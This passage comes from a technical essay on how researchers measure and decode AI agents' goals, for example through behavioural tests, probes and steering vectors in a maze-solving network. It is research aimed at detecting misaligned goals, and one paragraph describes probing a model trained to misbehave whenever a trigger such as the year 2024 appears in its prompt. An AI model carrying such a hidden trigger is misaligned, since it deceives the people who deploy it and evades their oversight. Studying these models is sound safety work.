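Some experiments could still help, such as leaving the corner empty. A mouse that wants the cheese and whose beliefs respond to evidence should then start looking elsewhere, whereas a mouse that wants the corner would have no reason to leave. This test works less well for an agent without memory, whose assumption about where the cheese is may be fixed in its weights. If no observation could change that assumption, it is doubtful that we should call it a belief. The best reason to do so would be finding separate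 states for the belief and the goal inside the network, which would require decoding its activations.

### Agents and devices

An agent might also behave as it does without pursuing anything. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, developed the comparison between agents and devices that Langosco and colleagues later used to define goal misgeneralization. If the two explanations are equally probable beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent, given its actions $y$ and observations $x$, is

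$$P(\text{agent} \mid y, x) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $M_g$ and $M_d$ are the average probabilities of the actions over the candidate goals and the candidate devices.

Orseau and colleagues tried it on a triangle moving around a grid with four colored balloons. Each candidate agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. Each candidate device's next move depended on its last move and what was directly in front of it, allowing about $10^{14}$ different rules. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

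| Path | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Toward one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

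The classification of the random moves was the least certain, with a probability of 0.92 that they came from a device. The path that changed direction was classified as an agent's only because the calculation allowed for an occasional change of goal. Without that allowance, the agent's figure would have been 92.14, and the path would have been classified as a device's.

The results also depend on what the lists contain. Only the balloons were on the list of goals, so the method could not attribute a goal of avoiding walls to the triangle that turned at each wall. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's priors and background knowledge. The coin agent would probably be a borderline case, because its behavior has a short description both as a goal ("get to the far right") and as a device ("press right, and jump when something is in the way").

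Calling something an agent in this sense reveals little about how it works internally. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo, whose policy network can play at a high level by reacting to each position without searching ahead. They still think it makes sense to describe the network as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much simpler than a list of its weights. The formula therefore cannot show that a system has a goal state, and it leaves the internal part of the role factor open.

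### How well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts an agent's choices than chance does. For a utility function $U$ and each level of success at it, they find the most random policy that achieves that level. These policies make up the set $\Pi_U$. They then take whichever of them best predicts the agent's actual policy $\pi$:

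$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi'(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\right)\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of available actions. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, cheese is to a mouse's left or right, and the mouse moves left or right. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, its score is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5$, or about 0.19. If it always goes toward the cheese, it scores 0.69, and if it moves at random, it scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, although they note that a minus sign would be easy to add.

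If the cheese is always in the corner, a mouse gets the same score for wanting the cheese as for wanting the corner. The scores differ only when the test includes mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. MacDermott and colleagues list this dependence on the mix of environments as a limitation of their measure, and suggest that true goals may be those that still predict behavior after the environment changes.

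The measure also tends to favor narrow goals over broad ones. In one experiment, a grid-world agent received a reward for reaching any square in a goal region. As MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the region, the agent's score for the actual reward fell. Its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if its goal was to reach only those.

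Similarly, the measure cannot single out the last effect in a chain as the agent's goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices tell us nothing more about a later outcome $T$ once we know an earlier outcome $S$, its score for $S$ is at least as high as its score for $T$. If the coin agent's button presses affected its reward only by bringing it into contact with the coin, its score for contact must be at least as high as its score for reward. At the extreme, any agent that never acts randomly gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs.

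### Predicting choices in new environments

Designers might not need to know an agent's goal if they could predict its choices directly. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove limits on such predictions for an agent whose utility is known but whose beliefs are not. They assume that the agent always makes the best choice according to its world model, and that it is *grounded*, meaning that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment.

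Bellot and colleagues give the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects recovery. A new group of patients will take a second drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to a level that 40% of patients had in training. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the training data equally well. In one, treatment 0 would help 20% of the new patients and treatment 1 would help 80%. In the other, treatment 0 would help 80% and treatment 1 would help 40%. The models disagree about patients whose blood pressure would normally be at a different level, because the training data include no cases where someone changed a patient's blood pressure. The system could have learned either model, so we can't tell from its record which treatment it would choose.

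More generally, suppose that utility runs from 0 to 1, the agent has no other information about the case, and an experimenter sets a variable to the value $z$. An observer can be sure that the agent will not choose $d^*$ if and only if some alternative $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(z)\,\mathbb{E}_d[Y \mid z] > P_{d^*}(z)\,\mathbb{E}_{d^*}[Y \mid z] + 1 - P_{d^*}(z),$$

where $Y$ is utility and the probabilities come from training. The left side is the worst result of $d$ that the data allow, and the right side is the best result of $d^*$. If $z$ was common in training, there is little room for doubt and the observer may be able to rule something out. As $z$ becomes rarer, the inequality approaches $0 > 1$. Cheese outside the corner never occurred in the mouse's training.

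These are worst-case results, since they allow for any world model that fits the data. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds are tighter if the observed agent is grounded in several environments, or if the observer knows something about the causal structure. If the agent knows only that some part of its environment has changed, and not how, an observer can't rule out any choice.

Grounding doesn't remove the belief confound. The mouse that is convinced the cheese is in the corner was right throughout training. This mouse violates a different assumption of the theorems, that the agent takes the change in its environment into account.

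The bounds also become weaker if the agent pursues a proxy for the recorded utility. Suppose the proxy counts as successes at least 90% of the recoveries on the official measure. The data from the medical example then show only that the system rates treatment 1 at most 0.64 below treatment 0, instead of at most 0.4. Without an assumption about how the proxy relates to the official measure, the data show nothing about how the system rates one treatment relative to the other.

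*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the term *goal-environment ambiguity* for cases where two goals make exactly the same policies optimal in every training environment, as the cheese and the corner did for the mouse. This is stricter than experimental ambiguity, which requires only that the observed policy be optimal for both goals. Suppose several equally short routes lead to $x$ and one of them passes through $y$. An agent that wants only $x$ could take any of them, while an agent that also values $y$ must take the one through $y$. If we see an agent take that route, we can't tell which kind it is, even though the maze doesn't have goal-environment ambiguity.

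For some pairs of goals, there may be nobody who can score the test that would tell them apart. The paper gives the example of an AI system trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. The system may learn to predict whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only on code with faults that the engineer would miss. Scoring the test therefore requires someone who can find those faults, whereas anyone can see whether an agent has reached a moved coin.

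### Whether goal-directedness is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard base their case against objective measurement partly on variations of MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example. In one, there is no cheese, so every way of moving is equally good for getting cheese, and a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering about. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse's choices affect the outcome then depends on how we model the situation.

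MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent always scores zero for a utility function it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in such a case, so a score of zero doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal.

Their objection about granularity is more fundamental. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that particular piece or any cheese, and it may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. We can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and it is hard to say in general which conditions belong there. They also imagine two mice that smell the same cheese and watch each other. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, the calculations quickly become unmanageable. In their view, a score for goal-directedness describes only how well a system fits the framework chosen to model it.

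The best reply is that a goal is a disposition that shows only in some environments. A maze with no cheese is a poor test of whether a mouse is interested in cheese, and adding cheese would improve it. MacDermott and colleagues already treat their score as a measure of evidence, and say that a low score doesn't necessarily mean an agent has no goal. The two mice make the calculation harder, but this doesn't affect tests of a single mouse.

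Much of the granularity problem has the same answer. If wanting this piece of cheese would ever lead to different behavior than wanting any cheese, an experimenter can test for the difference by swapping the pieces. Researchers can settle a question that matters, such as whether the coin agent will go back for a coin, without settling every such question. As in the gem experiments, researchers choose the candidate goals but not how well the agent's behavior fits them. Speed likewise depends on a frame of reference but is objective within each frame. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions.

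This reply doesn't help with distinctions that make no difference to behavior in any environment, such as the one a teleological theory draws between the two identical networks, one whose designers rewarded coins and one whose designers rewarded walls.

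## Decoding goal information from activations

When researchers cannot separate a mouse's goal from its beliefs using its behavior, they can try to read each of them from its network's activations. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some variable from the activations.

### Training and checking a probe

As Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, says, the basic idea is simple. Researchers run a network on many inputs, record its activations $h$ at a chosen layer, and label each record with the variable they care about, such as the column of the maze that contains the cheese. The network's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe predicts the label as

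$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b),$$

where $g$ turns scores into a prediction and training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. A nonlinear probe has one or more layers of its own in between. If the probe does much better than chance on new inputs, the activations carry information about the variable.

A powerful probe may succeed by working out the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a verb. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

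| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and memorized nearly all the random tags. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes with hundreds of hidden units are larger than necessary.

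*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to their control task because it gives each word a single tag, which makes memorization the best strategy, whereas real words such as "love" can be nouns or verbs. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, found that the alternative control from that paper leads to nearly the same choice of probes as the original one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how compactly the labels can be encoded using the probe. This measure varies less with the probe's settings.

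A control task for a maze network could assign each maze layout a random square as its pretend destination. If a probe learned the pretend destinations as accurately as the real ones, its success on the real ones would be little evidence that the network represents its destination.

### Information that a network does not use

A selective probe shows that information is present, but the network may never use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one set of training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any answer. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from a network trained on this data 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a similar network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained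 word representations the networks started with. When a network started with random ones instead, accuracy fell to about 61%.

Similarly, a maze network receives an image that includes the cheese, so its early layers will probably encode the cheese's location whether or not the mouse is seeking it.

*Amnesic probing* tests for use by deleting the information. If $w$ is the direction in which a linear probe reads a property, researchers replace $h$ with

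$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

and see whether the network's behavior changes. If it doesn't, the network may have ignored the property, or it may have a second copy elsewhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends probes as a source of hypotheses for causal tests and lists evaluating a model's alignment among their inappropriate uses.

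### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined probes with behavioral tests of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI language model. The model received each grid as text, with one symbol per square, and was told to reach the square marked G in as few steps as possible. It reasoned briefly in writing before each move.

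The model's moves were optimal 97% of the time in 7-by-7 grids and 79% of the time in 15-by-15 grids. It made no mistakes in open grids, but only 67% of its moves were optimal in dense mazes. Reflecting, rotating or transposing the grids made no significant difference, nor did swapping the start and the goal. Arghal and colleagues take this to show that the model responds to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. But the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the original grids had goals on every side, an agent with a habit of going right would do better on some reflected grids and worse on others, and its average would not change. The high accuracy is better evidence against such a habit.

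When the model had to complete a subgoal, picking up a key to open a door on the way to G, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward the key. In another test, two equally short routes led to G and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

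Arghal and colleagues suggest that the goal in the prompt competes with associations from the model's training, since keys usually mean progress in games. The prompt's explanation of how keys and doors work may also be responsible. It was included even when the grid had no door, with emphasis on the agent needing to get the key before it could open the door. Deleting that explanation and leaving the key in the grid would help to separate these possibilities.

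### Decoding the model's map

Arghal and colleagues then looked for a representation of the grid in the model's activations. They recorded activations at the formatting tokens just before the model starts reasoning. They gave a probe these activations and the coordinates of one square, and it predicted whether that square was the agent's position, the goal, a wall, open floor or outside the grid. They repeated this for every square to produce what they call a *cognitive map*.

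A nonlinear probe classified about 70% of squares correctly. Its accuracy was highest on 11-by-11 grids, at 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly, but the design of the linear probe could also explain the gap. The linear probe adds a score for the activations to a score for the coordinates. When the grid changes, its score for "wall" therefore changes by the same amount on every square, so it could not reconstruct a new maze however simply the model encoded it. Training a separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

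The nonlinear probe had 1,024 hidden units, about as many as the probes that Hewitt and Liang found too large, and Arghal and colleagues report no control task for it. Some of its success may have required little information from the activations. If every grid has an outer ring of wall, as the example in the prompt does, a probe could get 40 of the 121 squares in an 11-by-11 grid right from the grid's size alone.

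The results for the goal square are more convincing. The probe labeled between 83% and 99% of the true goal squares as goals, depending on the size of the grid. This figure, the probe's *recall*, is easy to inflate by applying the label freely, and the probe did label several neighboring squares as goals too. But its best guess was less than two steps from the true goal on average, even in 15-by-15 grids. If goals were equally likely anywhere inside such a grid, always guessing the center would be off by more than six steps on average. The activations therefore carry the goal's approximate location.

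### Mistaken moves and decoded beliefs

A decoded map offers a way to separate an agent's beliefs from its goals. If a move is wrong on the real grid but right on the map, the agent may have been pursuing its goal with a false picture of the world. On average, 58% of the model's mistaken moves were optimal on the decoded map, ranging from 37% in the densest mazes to 88% in nearly open grids. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures come from poor representations of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

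Their other figures make this less certain. Overall, 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map, so the real grid predicted its behavior better. Of the moves that looked wrong on the map, between 61% and 87% were right on the real grid, depending on its size. Many of the map's errors therefore probably come from the probe rather than the model. Mistaken moves can also fit the map by chance. In an open area, two of the four possible moves are often optimal, so a mistaken move will sometimes suit a goal that the probe has put in slightly the wrong place. Scoring the same mistakes on maps decoded from other grids would show how often this happens.

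Because the map is blurry, Arghal and colleagues also considered up to ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal. More of the model's moves then counted as optimal than on the real grid. But adding candidates makes more moves count as optimal regardless of what the model represents.

### Decoding plans

The same group trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder predicted all ten at once, so it could not use its prediction of one move to help with the next. The best decoder got the next move right 66% of the time after the model had finished reasoning, compared with 41.5% before the reasoning.

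Accuracy fell quickly for longer sequences. At best, the decoder got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, using activations from before the reasoning. Random guessing would do so 0.1% of the time, but real paths often repeat a direction, so a decoder could beat that figure without finding a plan. Larger decoders were not consistently more accurate, which Arghal and colleagues count as evidence that the decoders weren't solving the mazes themselves.

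Reasoning seems to have replaced information about the grid with information about the next move, since the accuracy of the map fell from 75% to 60% over the same period. But the decoder still missed the next move a third of the time, although Arghal and colleagues observe that the model had already settled on it by then. A probe's failure to find information is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks it.

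### Patching the activations

To test whether the model used the information the probes had found, Arghal and colleagues copied activations from one run into another, a technique called *activation patching*. In the second run, they had moved the agent or the goal so that a different move was best. If the copied activations controlled the model's choice, the model should have switched moves.

In 456 attempts, patching one layer at a time never changed the move, either at the formatting tokens where the probes had worked or at the grid tokens. Patching every layer at once changed the move, but only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer.

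These results do not demonstrate that the decoded map affects behavior, whereas researchers have changed a maze network's behavior by altering its activations. The model may still use its map, because after a change to one layer at the formatting tokens, it can still consult the original grid in the prompt.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, set a higher standard for such tests. They studied a network that predicts the motion of two colliding objects, and edited its hidden state once to correspond to a change in one object's velocity. The network then predicted the altered course for twelve steps without further help. The equivalent for a goal would be a single edit after which the agent kept pursuing a new destination, adjusting its route as it went.

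### What a probe's label refers to

The probe's "goal" label refers to the square marked G, so the probe shows that the model encodes where G is. A model that avoided G would need the same information. The instruction to reach G never varied across the grids, so no probe trained on these runs could learn to detect the aim. Researchers could instead keep the grid fixed and tell the model to go to G in some runs and to the key in others. But the probe might then detect only the wording of the instruction, so the most informative runs would be those in which the model was told to reach G and went for the key anyway.

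Probing creates a problem for the simple mapping, on which looking inside a network reveals a goal's role. It examines the network's activations, but it measures how closely they covary with a label taken from the maze. Informational theories count this kind of covariation toward reference. It also bears on what activates the state, which is one part of the role, but it doesn't show how the state combines with others or what actions it produces.

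Since the label comes from the world, it is ambiguous whenever two features of the world coincide. Suppose researchers train a probe on mazes of different sizes, with the cheese always in the upper right corner. The cheese and the corner are then always in the same column. A "cheese probe" and a "corner probe" would have identical training data and, with the same starting weights, would become the same classifier.

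Moving the cheese afterwards shows which feature the probe relies on, but this may not be the feature that matters to the network. Let $c$ be the cheese's column and $k$ the corner's. Suppose that one activation equals $c$ and another equals $3k$, so the network registers both columns perfectly but the corner's signal is three times as strong. The probe's prediction is $w_1 c + 3w_2 k$. In training $c = k$, so any weights with $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$ are perfect. A common penalty on large weights selects $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 0.3$, which gives

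$$\hat{c} = 0.1c + 0.9k.$$

In a new maze with the cheese in column 2 and the corner in column 12, the probe predicts that the cheese is in column 11. A researcher might conclude that the network no longer represents the cheese's location, even though one of its activations encodes the correct column.

Researchers can fix this by also training the probe on shifted environments. When the cheese is scattered around the mazes, the two labels differ, and separate probes could recover both exactly. This would show that the network contains both pieces of information, but not which one determines where the mouse goes.

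Labels for language models can be ambiguous in the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a probe for a model trained to misbehave whenever its prompt contained a trigger, such as the year 2024. Researchers built the probe from the difference between activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly. But the trigger and the misbehavior always occurred together, so the probe may have detected the trigger rather than an intention to misbehave, though this might not matter for a warning system.

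### What a log of goals would require

Chalmers argues that researchers need to recover more than the concepts active in a system. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Researchers also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, because it might believe that a war has broken out or have a war as its goal. Chalmers calls the attempt to recover both the proposition and the attitude *propositional interpretability*.

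The long-term aim is *thought logging*, which means keeping a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the resulting goal of making that move. For the mouse, it might list the goal of reaching the cheese and the judgment that the cheese is in the corner, which would distinguish this mouse from one that wants to reach the corner.

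Decoding already works to some extent for states that resemble beliefs. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to recover which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activations for a square from black to white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. Another group combined probes for names, for countries and for which name went with which country to recover whole propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy.

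Both projects needed to know the right answers in advance, which the researchers could get by looking at the board or the text. Chalmers observes that probing does not obviously extend to goals without independent information about what the system's goals are. For the coin agent, taking labels from the reward would assume that it wants coins, while taking them from its behavior would bring back the ambiguity that the probe was supposed to resolve. Researchers could start with cases where reward and behavior agree and then apply the probe where they differ, but the labels would have the same defect as those from mazes where the cheese is always in the corner.

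A probe of the coin agent's activations could miss its tendency to run right. Chalmers distinguishes active attitudes, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing attitudes, which it would encode in its weights, and the tendency may be a standing attitude. Like the tests on the gem-seeking agents, a probe also covers only the candidates that someone has thought of.

Chalmers suggests that if the relevant facts about the environment are unavailable, a log could record only narrow content or use descriptions, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". The coin agent's entry might then describe how its target looks on the screen without specifying what the target is.

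### Classifying goal-directedness

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to detect goal-directedness without identifying any particular goal. They count a policy as goal-directed to the extent that it is nearly optimal for many reward functions, especially *sparse* ones, which give rewards in only a few situations. Suppose a coin toss decides whether to produce a policy by optimizing it for a random reward or by choosing its actions at random. If a classifier correctly gives a policy $\pi$ a probability $p$ of having come from optimization, its score is

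$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{optimized})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random})} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4. A second version of the score compares policies optimized for sparse rewards with those optimized for rewards spread over every situation.

In artificial worlds with ten locations, the best clue was how often a policy stayed in place, which optimized policies did less than random ones. Xu and Rivera extended the method to Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on every token of a set of math solutions and others on only one or ten random tokens per solution, as a stand-in for sparse reward. A classifier learned to tell the copies apart by their activations. It also worked on copies trained on a second set of math problems, rating the one-token copies as the most sparsely trained, then the ten-token copies, then those trained on every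 token.

The classifier's labels describe how the copies were trained, and it is unclear how this relates to goals. All the copies learned to predict text. Training on one token per solution may also change a model less than training on every token, so the classifier might be detecting the size of the change. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that it may be picking up general features of the training process, and that they have no ground truth for goal-directedness. One of their checks, on agents in a taxi game, failed because a policy's rating stayed about the same when they altered 70 to 80 of its 500 actions so that it got stuck in loops.

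Rajcic and Søgaard object to the whole approach. They argue that two systems could pursue cheese by quite different internal means, so a classifier trained on one might not detect the goal in the other. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. A second classifier, given the networks' raw weights, did no better than chance at identifying which task each network had learned.

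The experiment shows only that the classifier failed to extract information that the weights contained. This is narrower than their conclusion that goals are not directly encoded. A network's weights determine what it does with every input, so running the networks on examples from both tasks would presumably have revealed which task each had learned. Xu and Rivera also used activations from copies of a single model, which makes a shared pattern more likely. The objection does apply to any attempt to use a probe trained on one agent on another agent with a different design or separate training.

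Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. In their view, its goal depends partly on its environment, so examining its internals could not reveal the whole goal. A two-factor theorist can agree. In the mouse's usual mazes, where only the cheese is yellow, a probe for cheese would succeed even though the mouse registers only color. Adding yellow objects that aren't cheese would expose the mistake of concluding that the mouse registers cheese. But it would not settle whether the mouse's goal refers to cheese, which on a teleological theory depends on what its past searches were rewarded for.

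## Intervening on the circuits of a maze agent

Once researchers have found the cheese's location in a mouse's activations, they can test whether the mouse uses it by changing those activations and seeing whether it goes somewhere else. Patching single layers never changed the moves of the language model that Arghal and colleagues studied, but interventions have worked much better on mice. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to change the activations of a network that Langosco and colleagues trained. During this mouse's training, the cheese could be anywhere in a 5-by-5 region at the upper right corner of the maze. The network has 3.5 million weights and no memory, and it sees the whole maze at every step.

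### When the mouse goes for the cheese

Mini and colleagues first examined how the mouse behaved when the cheese was outside that region. They collected 5,239 random mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner divide at a fork, so the mouse has to choose. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so training had given it more than a habit of going to the corner.

To see whether the choices followed a pattern, they fitted a statistical model that predicts the outcome from three distances. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese if the cheese was far from the corner, if the route from the fork to the cheese was long, or if the cheese was far from the fork in a straight line. The model predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of new mazes, whereas always predicting "cheese" would be correct in 71.4%. The distance between the cheese and the corner mattered most. Leaving it out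 lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other distances lowered it by less than a percentage point. The pattern was mostly the same in twelve other mice, whose training regions had different sizes.

The effect of straight-line distance is surprising, because the mouse can't walk through walls and an efficient mouse would consider only the number of steps to the cheese. Mini and colleagues suggest that cheese that looks close triggers the mouse to pursue cheese. They are less sure of this effect than of the effect of route length, because the two distances usually rise and fall together.

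They conclude that the mouse has several goals and that its surroundings determine which one it pursues. The same statistics on its choices at forks would fit a mouse that wants only cheese but detects it less reliably the farther it is from where cheese appeared in training. When this mouse missed the cheese, it would go to the corner, where the cheese used to be. Distance would then affect what the mouse sees rather than what it wants.

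### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The network processes an image by applying many small filters at every position. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a *channel*, and each activation in the grid corresponds to one part of the maze. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 in total. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels by eye and found 11 that tracked the cheese. In channel 55, for example, the activations were positive where the cheese was and negative nearly everywhere else, and the positive patch moved when the cheese did.

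To test whether the mouse used these channels, they *resampled* them by running the network on one maze while replacing the activations of the 11 channels with those from a different maze. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's location, a source maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behavior, and a source maze with the cheese somewhere else should make the mouse act as if the cheese were there.

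Across 200 mazes, resampling changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the source maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The 40% probably understates the channels' influence, since a new cheese location will often lead to the same move at the fork. The 11% means the channels also affect the mouse through something other than the cheese's location.

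A control experiment supports both points. Mini and colleagues measured how much resampling changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves, averaged over every free square in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Source maze has cheese in the same place | Source maze has cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

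The cheese's location made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels. But the difference was fairly small, and replacing those channels had a larger effect than replacing the others even when the cheese's location stayed the same. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than their hypothesis predicts. They suspect that the channels they picked have a large influence on behavior in general. The averages also include every corridor where the mouse has only one sensible move, which may hide large effects at a few forks.

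### Redirecting the mouse

In the most striking experiment, Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to 5.5, a large positive value, and left the other 32,767 activations at that layer unchanged. The mouse often went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation and ignored the real cheese. Because the network has no memory, they had to repeat the edit at every step. The result therefore falls short of the standard Liu and Chen set with their colliding objects, where one edit to a hidden state had lasting effects.

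The edit did not work everywhere. The mouse sometimes ignored the marked location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese, and it was harder to redirect to places far from its usual path to the corner. To measure this, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated how probable each move on the direct route to a target was. If the route takes $t$ steps, with the mouse choosing action $a_i$ in position $s_i$, their score is

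$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}.$$

This score is a typical probability per step, so long and short routes are comparable. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 after editing channel 55 and 0.695 after editing all 11 channels. Because the probabilities multiply along a route, this small difference per step adds up. If every step had exactly these probabilities, the mouse would walk straight to a target ten steps away 1.3% of the time with channel 55 edited and 2.6% of the time with all 11 edited.

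Putting real cheese at the target worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they did not find, because a good enough edit should have worked equally well if the 11 channels were the network's only way of registering cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard warn that even a single system may contain several algorithms for pursuing cheese, and this mouse seems to be an example.

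### Adding and subtracting cheese

Mini and colleagues also tried changing all 32,768 activations at once, using a *steering vector*. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, both times with the mouse at the start. The difference between the two sets of activations is the "cheese vector", which they then subtracted from the network's activations at every step as the mouse moved through the maze.

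The mouse mostly stopped going for the cheese. In 100 mazes, the median probability of taking the branch toward the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Random changes of a similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the effect did not come simply from disturbing the network. But adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese.

Mini and colleagues think that subtracting the vector has roughly the same effect as hiding the cheese. In some mazes the mouse behaved exactly as it did when they removed the cheese, though in a few it did not. This would explain why adding the vector had no effect, since the mouse could already see the cheese. If the vector represented how much the mouse wanted cheese, adding it should have increased cheese-seeking. It should also have worked wherever the cheese was, but a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese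 was within about two squares of its original position.

Turner, who supervised the project, made a second vector, for the corner, by comparing an ordinary maze with a copy that had an extra corridor leading to the extreme upper right. The mouse often stops short of that corner, but adding the vector made it go farther up and to the right. Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner, so the asymmetry was the reverse of the first vector's.

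Turner could not explain this. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that the vector raises this priority. But then lowering the priority should have had some effect. The explanation for the cheese vector may cover this case too. If adding the vector makes the network register an open path to the far corner, then in a maze without such a path, adding it will have an effect but subtracting it will not, because there is no path to hide. Both vectors would then change what the mouse registers about the maze without changing its goals.

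The corner vector often worked in mazes other than the one it came from, but not always. When Turner took the vector from a small maze and added it in a large one, the mouse headed for the middle of the large maze. Small mazes fill only part of the image, and solid wall fills the rest, so the corner of a small maze may lie in the same part of the image as the middle of a large one. If so, the vector picks out a place on the screen rather than the corner of whichever maze the mouse is in. Tests that only moved the cheese could not distinguish these two targets, so intervening on the network's internals provides evidence about reference that those tests could not.

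Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects at once. This is limited evidence that goals can combine, because ignoring the cheese never conflicts with going to the corner. A harder test would be to strengthen the pull of two places at once and check whether the mouse finds a route that visits both.

### Goal or belief: the dispute over channel 55

When the team first published these results, they described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. One reader asked why they had not called it the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. A belief about the cheese's location should change when the cheese moves, and channel 55 does. On this interpretation, the edit gave a false belief to a mouse that wanted cheese all along.

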